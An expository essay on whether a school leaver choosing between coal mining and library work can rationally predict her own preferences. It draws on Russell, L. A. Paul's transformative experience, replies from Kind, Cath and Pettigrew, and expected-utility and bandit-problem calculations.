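# Whether a person can know, before trying it, which occupation they will prefer

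## The school leaver's choice and the questions it contains

People usually choose an occupation before they have worked in it. They commit years to it after hearing about the work and perhaps watching someone do it. Philosophers and decision theorists ask whether a person can choose rationally without knowing how the work will feel or what they will want after years of doing it. Psychologists and economists measure how well people predict their own reactions. Computer scientists came to the subject later, when they began to design machines that infer what people want from what they say and do.

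A simple example illustrates most of the difficulty. An eighteen-year-old woman is leaving school in a town with two job vacancies, one at the coal mine and one at the public library. She has never been underground, and she has only used the library to borrow books. She has to take one of the jobs this summer, and someone asks her which she would prefer.

If she hesitates, she may be wondering what each job will be like, such as how it feels to spend eight hours in the dark or at an issue desk. Or she may be wondering which of the two she will prefer once she has done it, or which is better for her. In easy cases, one answer serves for all three questions. Someone who tastes two ice creams learns what they are like and which she prefers, and that largely settles which was better for her to have. With occupations, answering one question may not answer the others, as small changes to the story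 show.

Even if a trial month in each place taught her everything about how the work feels to a beginner, she would still not know what she will prefer at thirty. Ten years underground might make her care more about the loyalty of a crew than about quiet, or might wear out any pleasure she first took in the work. Nor would she know which job is better for her, since dust can damage a miner's lungs long before the miner feels anything.

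In another version of the case, she has records instead of a trial. Everyone of her background and temperament who went into the mine said ten years later that they would choose it again, and everyone who went into the library said the same of the library. She can predict with some confidence that she will prefer whichever job she takes. But she has learned nothing about how either job feels, and the records do not help her choose, because each job leads the people who take it to prefer it.

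Or suppose a doctor finds that she has a lung condition and that coal dust would disable her within a few years. The library is then very probably better for her, but she still knows no more about what a day in either place is like. Once in the mine, she might prefer it anyway, as a smoker may prefer to go on smoking. A philosopher who defines a good life as one in which a person gets what she prefers will object to separating what is better for her from what she prefers. But that philosopher still has to say which preferences count, and a preference produced by the mine itself does not obviously count.

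### Where the example comes from

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes a career counsellor who offers Alice, who is about to finish high school, a choice between becoming a coal miner and becoming a librarian. Alice replies that she is uncertain which she prefers. Russell thinks her reply is reasonable and identifies several kinds of uncertainty in it. Alice has what he calls epistemic uncertainty about her own preferences, such as whether she prefers coal dust or book dust. She also has computational uncertainty, because she cannot work out how she would make the best of each career. A Go player comparing two positions has the same difficulty, even though the whole board is visible. Finally, Alice is uncertain about facts in the world, such as whether the local mine will last.

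Russell used the pairing again in Preposterous Universe's *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, an episode of the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast. He describes a sixteen-year-old school leaver who has "some vague feelings" about the two jobs and a few images picked up here and there. Russell concludes that if people are this unsure of their own preferences, no machine will in practice come to know those preferences perfectly.

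In both places Russell introduces the jobs with the example of the durian, a fruit that some people adore and others compare to sewage. He had deliberately not tried it and did not know whether he would like it. After writing the chapter, he discovered that the philosopher L. A. Paul had already used the durian in *Transformative Experience* (2014) to argue that this kind of ignorance is a serious problem for the standard theory of rational choice.

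Taking a job has much more serious consequences than tasting a fruit. Someone who dislikes durian can stop after one mouthful, and tasting it doesn't change anyone's values. Russell discusses experiences that change what people want, but only some pages after Alice's interview, and when he tells her story he doesn't ask which job would be good for her. Her case includes all the questions above only if we add that a job might change what she wants and ask which job would be good for her.

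### Preference, utility and well-being

A preference is a particular person's ranking of one option above another at a particular time. The school leaver may rank the library above the mine on her last day of school and have a different preference at thirty. A stated preference is what a person says she would choose or rank higher, as when she tells the counsellor "librarian". A revealed preference is what an observer infers from a person's choices, as when she signs on at the mine and an economist concludes that she prefers mining. Either can mislead, since she may have said "librarian" to please her mother, and signed on at the mine because the library job didn't start until autumn and she needed to pay rent in July.

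The school leaver's informed preference is the one she would have if she knew the relevant facts, including what it is like to live with each option. She says "librarian" today, but perhaps she would choose the mine if she fully understood both lives.

Russell warns against reading too much into Alice's choice between "librarian" and "coal miner". The words describe so little of what would follow that they are barely options, and her choice is only indirect evidence of what she prefers. In his account, people's preferences are really about whole future lives. He imagines a person who experiences compressed films of two of her possible futures and then picks one. She might not be able to tell from a plot summary which she would pick, but he holds that there is still an answer, "based on who you are now".

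If the film of twenty years underground changes the school leaver as much as living those years would, then mining has already changed the person who gives the verdict, and she is no longer quite the school leaver who began watching. If the film leaves her as she was, it has omitted part of what those years are like. Russell's thought experiment works well for the durian, where the taster stays the same throughout, but it is much less clear that it works for a career.

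Utility is a number for how strongly a person prefers an outcome. The school leaver might give 60 to a working life in the library and 80 to one in a mine that stays open. Russell (2022) sketches the idea's history in *If We Succeed*. In the seventeenth century, Antoine Arnauld proposed that people should act to get the best result on average, weighting each possible outcome by its probability. In the eighteenth, Daniel Bernoulli replaced money in this calculation with an inner quantity he called utility. In the twentieth, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions can be described as maximising the average of some such quantity. One condition is transitivity, which means that if she prefers the mine to the library and the library to a shop, she must prefer the mine to the shop.

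In this theory, preferences come first and the numbers only describe them, so a utility of 80 is not an amount of pleasure. Russell gives the example of someone choosing between two sequences of momentary enjoyment, either 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 or 0, 0, 40, 0, 0. The first has the higher total, 50 against 40, but she may prefer the second, which breaks no mathematical law. Similarly, the school leaver could give the mine the higher utility because of one splendid year among several flat ones.

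Expected utility is the average of the utilities of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Say there is one chance in four that the mine closes early, an outcome to which she gives 20. The expected utility of taking the mining job is then

0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 20 = 65,

which beats the library's 60 (treating the library, for simplicity, as a sure thing). If the chance of closure were one in two, the figure would drop to 50 and she should take the library. The two jobs come out level when the chance is exactly one in three.

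Well-being, or how well a life goes for the person who lives it, is also different from preference. The school leaver might rank the mine first because her younger brother works there and she wants to look after him. If she took the job, she would get what she prefers but might well have a worse life for it.

### Ordinary and transformative uncertainty

Whether the mine will close is an ordinary uncertainty. She lacks a fact, or at least good evidence about one, and she can find out how much coal is left, who buys it, and what the owners have told the union. What she learns will change the probability she gives to closure, and if it moves past one in three, her decision should change. Wages and accident rates are uncertain in the same way.

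Young people do make mistakes about facts of this sort. Conlon and Patel (2022), in *What Jobs Come to Mind?*, used a nationally representative survey and their own surveys at Ohio State University to study what American students believe about the jobs that follow from each field of study. First-year students systematically and greatly exaggerated the chance that a subject leads to its most distinctive job, such as counsellor for psychology or journalist for journalism. These students were choosing a subject at university rather than between two vacancies in one town, but a school leaver could easily make the same kind of mistake about the mine or the library. A table showing what graduates in each subject actually went on to do would give students the information they lacked, whether or not they acted on it.

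The 80 stands for how strongly she prefers a life in a working mine. No table of that kind supplies it, and she chose it without ever having been down a mine. If she cannot bear the dark, the number should have been something like 10, and she would be relieved to see the mine close. Better figures on the coal trade would not have helped her foresee this.

Transformative uncertainty is uncertainty about how one will value an option when only living through it would settle the question and doing so may change one's values. The definition joins two of Paul's ideas, which *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) also brings together. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches a person what something is like and, according to the theory, nothing else could have taught them this. It is personally transformative if it changes a person's core preferences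 or values. A first shift underground might be epistemically transformative, and twenty years of shifts might be personally transformative. Eating durian is at most epistemically transformative, so a person who wonders whether she will like it is not transformatively uncertain in the full sense.

The school leaver's choice does not necessarily fit the definition, which requires both that she can find out how she will value a job only by doing it and that the job will change her values. Russell remarks that a person could find out more about her taste for durian by comparing her DNA with that of people who love it and people who hate it. If something similar were possible for jobs, the school leaver could learn a good deal about whether she would like mining without learning what mining is like, and the first condition would not be met. Evidence is also needed on how far a job changes a person's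 values, and the answer may differ a great deal between mining and library work.

The whole problem can also be treated as ordinary uncertainty, as Russell explains in an endnote. The school leaver can say that she is certain she likes likeable jobs but unsure whether mining is one of them, instead of saying that she is unsure whether she likes mining. Her doubt about herself then looks like a doubt about the mine, and she can put a probability on it as she did with closure. If she thinks a working mine is equally likely to deserve 80 or 10, she enters the average, 45. Russell calls this "just a trick", though a respectable one, and credits the economist John Harsanyi with the papers that established it in game theory in the 1960s.

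The trick is sound as long as "likeable" means likeable to one person with settled tastes. If the job may change a woman's tastes, the calculation could use either her tastes when she signs the contract or her tastes ten years later, and the arithmetic doesn't determine which to use. Russell makes a similar distinction between preference update, in which someone learns more about preferences she was unsure of, and preference change, in which the preferences themselves change for some reason other than new evidence about them.

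*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* goes further and treats the redescription itself as a danger. A system can estimate a person's chances of admission or employment and rank her possible paths. But the paper argues that it cannot remove the uncertainty of entering a future whose value the experience may change for her, and that it may make this uncertainty look like a gap in the facts that a better forecast could fill. The warning seems right about changing values, but it is weaker where she merely does not know how the work feels. A reliable forecast that she would hate the mine would be worth having even if it did not help her understand what working in the dark is like.

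In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell proposes that a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, with human behaviour as its ultimate source of information about them. The school leaver's case matters for such machines because whatever she tells the counsellor or signs at the mine is partly a guess about herself. A machine that treated the guess as settled could help her into the wrong job. An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a machine tries to serve a person's preferences without knowing them at the start. Even there, the machine's designers would have to decide whether it should serve the preferences she has at eighteen or the ones the work will give her.

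## Whether one can know what a job is like before doing it

A miner could spend a whole evening describing his work to the school leaver, and on L. A. Paul's view she would still not know what it is like. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, makes the argument about having a first child, and notes that she has applied it elsewhere to choosing a career. In outline it runs:

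1. A person can learn what some experiences are like only by having them.
2. How such an experience feels makes a large difference to its value for her.
3. She cannot judge that value, even roughly, without knowing what the experience is like.
4. So she cannot rationally assign a value to the experience before she has had it.

A calculation of expected utility needs a value for every outcome that matters. Paul concludes that someone who imagines family life, likes what she imagines and has a child for that reason has not chosen rationally. Nor has someone who imagines it, shudders and stays childless. Either may turn out to be right, but only by luck. (Paul does think there are other rational grounds for choosing, such as wanting to discover what the new life is like.)

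*Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of Paul's book *Transformative Experience*, describes a more fanciful case. A woman gets one chance to become a vampire. All her friends have already become vampires, and they love their new lives but tell her that a human cannot understand. She cannot compare a vampire's life with her own because she knows only what her own is like. Her friends' enthusiasm is also doubtful evidence, since becoming vampires may have caused it.

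Paul thinks parenthood has the same structure. Before her first child is born, a woman has never held a newborn of her own or lived through the exhaustion of caring for one, and nothing else she has done is similar enough to tell her what it will be like. She therefore doesn't know whether it will bring elation or despair, how strong the feeling will be, or whether she will still love her cat as much.

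In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019), Paul adds that an epistemically transformative experience must be of a kind new to the person, and that it gives her a new ability to imagine and mentally simulate situations of that kind. Paul's examples include becoming a lawyer and joining the military.

### Mary and the taste of Vegemite

The best-known support for the first premise is a story that the philosopher Frank Jackson published in 1982. Mary, a scientist, has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour and colour vision. One day she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. Kind (2018), in *What Imagination Teaches*, reports that nearly everyone in the debate, except Paul Churchland and Daniel Dennett, thinks Mary then learns something new, which is what it is like to see red. Jackson took this to refute physicalism, the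 view that the physical facts are all the facts there are. L. A. Paul needs only the claim that Mary learns something, and in her version Mary has no special scientific knowledge.

Lewis (1988), in *What Experience Teaches*, argued that Mary gains the abilities to remember seeing red, imagine it and recognise it, rather than knowledge of a further fact. This would explain why her studies were not enough, since someone can learn every fact about bicycles and still be unable to ride one. Lewis thought that nobody could get these abilities without having the experience, except through neurosurgery or magic.

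Paul's account of choice relies on the ability to imagine. Someone who has done a thing before can picture doing it again and see how the prospect strikes her, but she can't do this for something unlike anything she has done.

Lewis, who had never tasted Vegemite, remarked that hearing it resembles Marmite is no use to someone who has not tasted Marmite either. Paul repeats the remark to argue that descriptions cannot prepare anyone for parenthood. But someone who has eaten Marmite does learn something from the comparison. Similarly, a school leaver who has never worked in a mine or a library may well have done things that resemble parts of both jobs.

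### What she can find out about the two jobs

A woman considering a job in a mine can learn some of what it is like before she takes it. If the mine allows visitors, she could learn in one afternoon how it feels to drop in the cage, breathe the air at the bottom, and see nothing when the guide switches off the lamps. Films would show her the machines and the pace of the work, though not the taste of the dust. She could piece together some of the rest from her own life, if she has sat through a power cut, shouted over the noise of a hotel kitchen, and played in a hockey team whose goalkeeper relied on her. An uncle who works at the mine, if she has one, could tell her which parts of the week he dreads.

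Suppose a woman is considering a job at a library she has visited many times. She can investigate it more easily than a job somewhere she has never been. She knows from sitting exams what it is like to keep quiet for three hours, and she learned what sorting is like in a Saturday job at a shoe shop. A librarian could tell her what it is like to work at the desk on a wet November day, or to deal with a visitor who complains about the heating every day.

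Some of the most useful things a school leaver can learn about a job are plain facts. *Transformative Experience*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of the debate, includes an argument about parenthood by the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin. Anyone can know beforehand that parents usually lose sleep and run short of money, and many graduate students already know very well how both feel. Likewise, if the early shift starts at six and the school leaver once had a paper round, she has some idea of how the start of that shift will feel.

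Whether mining is a new kind of experience for the school leaver depends on how narrowly one defines kinds of experience. Kind gives the example of a climber who has been up Kilimanjaro and Mount Whitney and is used to ice axes and oxygen masks. Everest is a new kind of experience for this climber only if "climbing Everest" is a kind of its own. But if kinds are that narrow, tasting one particular strawberry is a new kind of experience too, and Paul does not count that as transformative. If the school leaver has been caving, she may already be familiar with hard work in the dark among people who depend on each other, even though working at this particular mine is certainly new to her.

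An afternoon's visit is least likely to show her how the job feels after a thousand shifts, or about four years at five shifts a week. By then the drop in the cage will probably feel as ordinary as a bus ride, and how much she likes the job may depend on boredom, her back, and whether she can still stand the people she works with. On the visit she mostly experiences the novelty, which will wear off.

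This is a real gap in the school leaver's knowledge, but it differs from Mary's. A recruit has the same gap even after a month of working underground. The school leaver does know something about repetition. She has been to school on well over two thousand days, and can remember how a building that frightened her in the first week became too familiar to notice.

She knows the library's sights and sounds better, but only as a borrower. Paul says that looking after other people's children teaches someone how to hold a baby or change a nappy, but not what it is like to have a child of one's own. Borrowing books may be a similarly limited guide to library work. If she worked at the desk, she would have to enforce the quiet she now enjoys, and she could not leave when she was bored.

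Familiarity with a job can also make the school leaver overconfident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers an argument by the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, who blames much of our ignorance on details that never occur to us. For example, few people have considered that if a giraffe drank coffee, the coffee would be cold before it reached the stomach. Arpaly adds that people who trust their imagination too much dismiss testimony that would have corrected them. The school leaver knows that she knows little about mining, so she will probably question her uncle closely, but she may not think to question the librarian, whose job seems familiar.

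### Imagining the job from its parts

Lewis held that people can imagine an experience because they have had it. Kind argues that a person can sometimes come to know what an experience is like by imagining it, through a method she calls imaginative scaffolding. Someone who has walked other desert trails and seen pictures of an oasis can add, subtract and adjust until she has a good idea of a trail that leads to one. Kind thinks a childless person can use the same method to imagine parental love, starting from the love she has felt for a parent, a friend or a dog. If most people fail, that may be because they try for only a few minutes, whereas Kind's son practised a trick table tennis serve hundreds of times before he could usually manage it one time in three.

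Kind supports her claim about skill with examples of remarkable people. The inventor Nikola Tesla designed machines in his head, down to the measurements. Temple Grandin, an animal scientist, designed cattle-handling equipment by picturing it from a cow's point of view and imagining it in use in all weathers. These examples show that some people can imagine very well how equipment will work. They are weaker evidence that anyone can imagine how five years of a job will feel, and a school leaver cannot check what she imagines by building a prototype.

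Kind has more direct evidence from a few people in her audiences, who told her they had seriously tried to imagine parental love before becoming parents. All of them said they had got it more or less right. If many people could do this reliably, Paul could not attribute their success to luck. But only a few people said this, and they were comparing parenthood with a memory of what they had imagined, which parenthood may have altered.

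Paul could reply that some experiences cannot be divided into parts that a person could experience separately. She writes in the *Précis* that being in love is a blend of emotion, belief and desire, and that nobody could take away the sensory part and still have the feeling. Relying on a crew in the dark may be such a blend. Someone who knew reliance from hockey and darkness from a power cut could combine the two and still be wrong about what relying on a crew in the dark is like.

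Paul also replies, in *Reply to Symposiasts* (2019), that an "epistemic wall" separates people who have had an experience from people who have only observed it. She grants that we can train our imaginations to do better, but doubts that such training or any work of art will get us over the wall. She suggests that anyone who disagrees try telling a Vietnam veteran that they know what his war was like because they have seen a graphic film about it.

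The veteran would be right to object to someone who claimed to know what he knows, but he would have much less to complain about if the person claimed only to understand his war a little better than before. Similarly, the school leaver needs to know enough about mining to compare it with the library, but she doesn't need to know everything her uncle knows.

### What other people can tell her

Cath (2018) begins *Knowing What It Is Like and Testimony* with a puzzle. Philosophers often say that nobody can learn what an experience is like from books, yet people keep writing and reading books that promise to teach this. Karl Marlantes wrote *What It Is Like to Go to War* partly for young people who might have to fight. Nancy Sherman, a philosopher, has interviewed hundreds of veterans but has never been to war. It sounds wrong to say that she knows what war is like, but also wrong to say that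 she knows no more about it than Mary, the scientist in a thought experiment who has never seen color, knows about red.

Cath argues that knowledge of what an experience is like comes in grades, which he names after medals. People who have fought in a war have gold-standard knowledge of how it feels, while people who know about it only from descriptions have bronze. People have silver if they have not fought but can connect the descriptions with similar experiences of their own. For example, an ambulance officer who has dealt with badly injured and violent people may recognise some of the feelings in a veteran's account. Silver covers a wide range because the similarity can be close or remote.

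After an evening of her uncle's stories about mining, the school leaver has bronze-standard knowledge of the job. She also has some silver-standard knowledge of the parts she can connect to her own experience in the kitchen or on the hockey team.

Cath (2022), in *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection*, uses these grades against Paul's argument. If knowing what mining is like requires gold-standard knowledge, then clearly only people who have mined can have it. But the argument then also requires that nobody without gold-standard knowledge can judge the value of mining even roughly, which is far from obvious. If silver-standard knowledge counts as knowing, the claim about value becomes more plausible, but then a person can know what mining is like without having done it. Cath concludes that Paul's argument seems sound only because "knowing what it is like" changes meaning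 partway through.

Paul could insist that a rough judgement of value does require the kind of knowledge that comes only from having had the experience. Cath replies by looking at how people judge things they have already done. He gives the example of Stephanie, who has often been on holiday to the Isle of Skye and is deciding whether to go again. Paul accepts that Stephanie can decide by imagining another holiday there, but what she imagines leaves out most of the detail of a week on Skye. If imagining something in so little detail is good enough when it draws on memories of Skye, then in principle it could also be good enough when it draws on similar experiences.

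The argument shows that imperfection alone does not make the school leaver's picture of mining useless. It does not show that her picture is as good as Stephanie's, and Cath doesn't say that it is. He accepts that many people lack suitable experiences to build from, or hear misleading accounts. Stephanie also has the advantage of remembering whether she enjoyed herself, but this gives Paul little support, because one person can tell another whether they enjoyed something.

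Paul has also replied to critics by widening what counts as having had the experience. Elizabeth Harman argued that looking after a much younger sister had taught her something about being a parent. Paul answered that this already sounded like a form of parenting, so Harman could know what parenting was like without being a counterexample. The reply protects the definition but weakens the argument, because if similar experiences can count as the experience itself, then whether mining is epistemically transformative for the school leaver depends on what she has already done.

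### Knowing that she will like it

A person might also know that she would like mining without knowing what it is like, as Paul accepts. Someone can tell a man born blind that green will be his favourite colour once he can see, but he will be no closer to knowing how green looks. Paul agrees that expert advice can supply the missing value. But Paul says it cannot give a person an understanding of the life she is choosing, and she may want that understanding before she accepts what she must give up for it.

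This is a large concession, because the third premise says that nobody can judge the value of an experience without knowing what it is like. Paul makes a similar one in the paper on parenthood, where she imagines that a perfect physical duplicate of you has had a child. The duplicate probably could not convey to you what it was like, but if the duplicate told you what values to assign, you could put them into the usual calculation. Paul sets the case aside as science fiction, which it is, but the school leaver may have a cousin with much the same temperament who went into the mine three years ago. Though the cousin is not a duplicate, what she says about the job is some evidence of how the school leaver would value it.

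Paul objects that words like "delicious" and "disgusting" are not informative enough. Someone who is told she will find Vegemite delicious still does not know how intense the pleasure will be, so she cannot assign it a value. "You'll love it down there" has the same problem. But people can convey how strongly they prefer something without describing any feeling. Suppose that miners much like the school leaver turn down library jobs until the library pays a fifth more than the mine does. She then has a rough measure of how strongly they prefer mining, which is the kind of information she needs for the calculation.

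She would still have to decide whether she resembles those miners in the ways that matter. The philosopher Sarah Moss explains the difficulty with a childbirth example that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Suppose half of all mothers describe giving birth as miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who might decline one cannot claim to know that her chance is one in two. Similarly, half of the mine's recruits might come to love the work, but only a tenth of those who hate taking orders, and at eighteen she may not know whether she hates taking orders.

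How much she needs to know also depends on what makes an experience valuable. In *What's So Great About Experience?*, Kauppinen argues that it is the experience's broadly hedonic quality, roughly how good or bad it feels. If he is right, she doesn't need to know exactly how a coal seam smells. It would be enough to know whether the days would mostly be pleasant, and her cousin may be able to help her find that out.

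### Jobs compared with new senses

Paul's argument is strongest where a person has had no similar experience. Cath accepts it for one of her cases, a blind saxophonist who has a single chance of an operation that would let him see. Nothing he has heard or touched is enough like seeing for him to work out what a sunset would be worth to him. Kind sees a slight possibility of imagining the new experience even in cases like this. Musicians with enough training can imagine a chord they have never heard if someone names the notes, and Churchland has suggested that colours may have a similar hidden structure. If they do, Mary might be able to imagine red from inside her room, though Kind admits that this involves a lot of "ifs".

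Working in the mine or the library would mainly involve things the school leaver already knows something about, such as noise, tiredness, boredom and other people's moods, and neither job would give her a new sense. But the combination would be new to her, and the job would last longer than anything she has done except school. In *Transformative Experiences*, Pereira lists starting a new career as a likely candidate for a transformative experience, but notes that no candidate is sure to transform everyone. Cath proposes asking how well a particular person can now imagine an experience, and whether she could come to imagine it better, instead of looking for a fixed list of transformative experiences. On this approach, mining might be epistemically transformative for one girl in the school leaver's class but not for another who goes caving at weekends. The first girl could make it less so by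 going on the visit and talking to some miners.

A school leaver can often rule a job out more easily than she can be sure of liking it. Cath gives the example of a woman who has never been caving but knows she is claustrophobic, and so can judge fairly well what caving would be worth to her. Similarly, a school leaver who panics in lifts already has good reason to turn down a job in a mine. But even if confined spaces, darkness and dust don't bother her, the job may still have some feature she would hate and hasn't thought to ask about.

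## Choosing rationally while unsure of one's own tastes

After visiting the mine and questioning her uncle and her cousin, the school leaver still doesn't know whether she would like working there. We can assume for now that her tastes are fixed, so there is already a fact about how much she would like a year underground, and the year won't change it. L. A. Paul holds that she cannot put a value on that year until she has lived it, so she cannot calculate an expected utility. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew replies in *Transformative experience and decision theory* that she can treat her own utilities as uncertain, just as she would the price of coal.

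### Averaging over unknown tastes

Decision theorists describe a choice by listing the acts a person could perform and the states the world might be in. The school leaver's states so far are "the mine stays open" and "the mine closes". Pettigrew would have her divide them further, so that "the mine stays open" becomes "it stays open and I would value the work at 9", "it stays open and I would value the work at 2", and so on. Each finer state specifies a utility, so she knows what the job is worth to her in that state. She doesn't know which state is the real one, but she can assign probabilities to them. Russell credits essentially the same trick to Harsanyi.

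She can list the utilities mining might have for her without knowing what mining feels like, because utilities are only numbers and she already knows the possible numbers. "I would value mining at 9" is then an ordinary hypothesis about the world, and she can collect evidence for or against it.

Suppose, leaving closure aside, that a year in the library is worth 5 to her. She thinks there is a 0.3 probability that a year in the mine is worth 9 and a 0.7 probability that it is worth 2. (She might anchor the scale in years she has already lived, so that 9 is as good as her best year at school and 2 as bad as her worst.) On average the mine is worth

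0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.1,

and she should take the library job.

Pettigrew (2017), in *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action*, uses the example of adoption and imagines that 10% of parents value being a parent at 10, 60% at 3 and 30% at −12. Someone who has no other evidence, and is certain that an application to adopt would succeed, could use those percentages as the probabilities that she would value parenthood at each level. Its expected value would then be −0.8, even though seven parents in ten are glad to be parents, because the other three dislike it much more than most of the seven like it. So the school leaver needs some idea of how much miners like or hate their work, as well as what share of them like it.

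Pettigrew points out that Paul's objection doesn't affect every version of decision theory. Many theorists take preferences as basic and use utilities only to summarise them, so nobody has to consult her utilities before choosing. Others use the theory to judge the choice and ignore the reasoning behind it. On their view, a man who takes an umbrella because Mary Poppins would have taken one is rational if taking it maximised his expected utility. But neither version much helps the school leaver, who has no settled preference yet and wants to reason her way to one. She needs the version that Paul attacks, so she also needs Pettigrew's repair or something like it.

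If the repair failed, the problem would extend far beyond the choice of occupation. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, observe that someone who accepts a first date has some small chance of becoming a parent as a result. If she cannot value parenthood, she cannot calculate whether to go on the date. By the same reasoning, the school leaver could not evaluate the library job, since she might meet the father of her children there. This doesn't prove Paul wrong, but if her argument is sound, it rules out calculation for nearly every decision.

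### A trial year

So far the school leaver's choice has been permanent, but people can usually leave a job. Suppose she will work for 40 years and counts every year equally. The library gives her 40 × 5 = 200, and the mine gives her 40 × 4.1 = 164 if she stays whatever happens.

Now suppose she can work in the mine for one year, find out whether it is worth 9 or 2 to her, and then choose freely. If it is worth 9 she stays, and if it is worth 2 she moves to the library and gets 5. From the second year on she can therefore expect

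0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 5 = 6.2

a year, and the whole plan is worth

4.1 + 39 × 6.2 = 245.9.

This beats the library by 45.9, although the mine is the worse job on average. The trial leaves her 0.9 worse off in the first year (4.1 instead of 5) but 1.2 better off in each later year, so it would be worthwhile even if she meant to work for only two years.

She may lose something by moving, because the library may have filled its vacancy, or she may have to retrain or start again on a beginner's wage. She bears this loss only if she dislikes the mine, which has a probability of 0.7, so the trial is worth making unless the loss exceeds 45.9 ÷ 0.7, or about 65.6, which is what 13 years in the library are worth to her. If she can never leave, the mine is worth 164 again and she should choose the library, even though her tastes and evidence are the same.

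She might also misjudge the work after one year. If people do so one time in five, some who would have loved the work will leave, and some who will always hate it will stay for good. The plan is then worth about 220, still more than the library.

Mathematicians call this a bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts. Each pull wins or loses money and teaches her something about the machine, so it can be worth playing one that looks poor on average. One way to solve such problems is to give each machine an index, which is the sure payment per round that would make the gambler indifferent between taking it for ever and trying the machine first. Over the school leaver's 40 years, the mine's index is about 8.6, more than twice its average. She should try the mine before settling for any job she knows is worth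 less than 8.6.

Economist Robert Miller's 1984 paper *Job Matching and Occupational Choice* applied bandit theory to occupations. His model implies that inexperienced workers should often start with the jobs whose outcomes are most uncertain, since they have the most time left to benefit if a job suits them and can leave if it doesn't. A 63-year-old woman with the same tastes and doubts as the school leaver would have much less reason to try working underground.

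In a bandit problem, a person learns about a job only by doing it, but economists also study people who learn their tastes in other ways. Duraj (2018), in *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility*, describes an undergraduate who may end up in finance, the tech industry, government, graduate school or a start-up. Grades, internships and comments from teachers give her signals about where she will end up. Meanwhile, she learns how much she would like each career. At some point her tastes settle, though her chances of getting each job may keep changing. Duraj assumes that nothing the student does affects how fast she learns.

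If the school leaver were like this student, she would have no reason to try mining first. She could work in the library for a year, learn whether she would like mining, and then choose. This plan would be worth 5 + 39 × 6.2 = 246.8, which is 0.9 more than the trial, because she avoids a first year in what is probably the wrong job. Her position is probably between the two models. She will learn some things about herself at twenty wherever she works, such as whether she can bear taking orders, but she will learn others only by working in the mine.

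### Where the probabilities come from

The 0.3 in these sums was an assumption, and the school leaver needs some reason to use it. Dougherty and colleagues name three sources of evidence about the value of an experience one has not had: testimony, resemblance to things one has already done, and other people's behaviour. She has already used the first two. Behaviour can be evidence because anyone who sees a dog racing up and down a beach, chasing gulls and wagging its tail, can tell that it is enjoying itself without knowing what it is like to be a dog. Likewise, she could watch the miners leave at the end of a shift, or find out which of them take every chance of overtime and which are often off sick, though people also work overtime because they need the money.

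The psychologists Zimmerman and Ullman, whose work appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, have modelled how people judge unfamiliar things by their resemblance to familiar ones. Someone offered an unfamiliar yellow grape can use what she knows about green and red grapes, and someone who has never eaten a grape can use what she knows about other fruit. The less similar her past experience is to the new option, the wider the range of values she should allow for it.

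The evidence will often be poor. Dougherty and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then another tube of toothpaste. How confident anyone should be that toothpaste will come next is unclear. What friends say about parenthood can be just as hard to interpret. But the stranger's bag contains nothing transformative, so Dougherty and colleagues conclude that messy evidence is a general problem for decision theory and that the novelty of an experience adds nothing to it. That seems right in theory, though novelty makes messy evidence more likely because it removes one good source of evidence, a person's memory of her own reactions.

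The school leaver may not need to know precisely how likely she is to value the mine at 9. She can instead work out how likely it must be for the trial to be worthwhile, which depends on how much she would lose by leaving the mine.

| Cost of moving to the library after a year | Lowest probability of valuing the mine at 9 that makes the mine worth choosing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% |
| 20 | 12.6% |
| 40 | 21.2% |
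| 65.6 | 30% |
| She can never leave | 42.9% |

If she can change jobs freely, she should try the mine even if she is almost sure she will hate it, provided it would be worth 9 to her if she is wrong. If the choice is for life, she needs much better evidence that she would like it.

Sarah Moss objects to using figures like these for a different reason: she thinks a probability can give someone a reason to act only if it amounts to knowledge. As her childbirth example showed, the share of all recruits who love the work may not apply to the school leaver, so it doesn't count as knowledge of her own chances. Pettigrew agrees that the school leaver shouldn't simply copy the overall figure, but thinks she can factor in her doubt about which group she belongs to. Suppose a third of recruits hate taking orders, and 10% of them love the work, compared with 40% of the others. The overall figure is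 30%. If she thinks she is equally likely to be in either group, her own figure should be 25%.

Moss could say that this estimate still isn't knowledge, since other traits the school leaver has never considered may matter. Pettigrew answers that this standard is too strict. Under it, nobody could know even that rain in the next ten minutes is at least 50% likely when the stakes were high, because nobody knows all the causes of the weather. He also notes that a doctor choosing a treatment that cured 98% of patients in trials would face the same objection, because her patient might belong to a group in which it usually fails. Most people would want the doctor to look for better evidence if she had time, and otherwise to use the evidence she has.

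The school leaver might decide that her evidence supports only a range of probabilities, say from 10% to 50%. Some theorists would permit any option that is best on at least one probability in the range, while stricter ones would permit only an option that is best on all of them. If taking the mining job commits her for life, the more permissive theorists allow her either job and the stricter ones allow her neither. But if she can leave freely after a year, trying the mine is best at every probability in the range, so both groups permit it.

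### Outcomes she cannot describe

The school leaver gave the mine only two possible values, 9 and 2. She may have left something out, and she may be unable to say what. Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, argue that transformative choices are unusual because the person doesn't know all the possible outcomes beforehand, whereas in an ordinary gamble she knows them and is unsure only which will happen.

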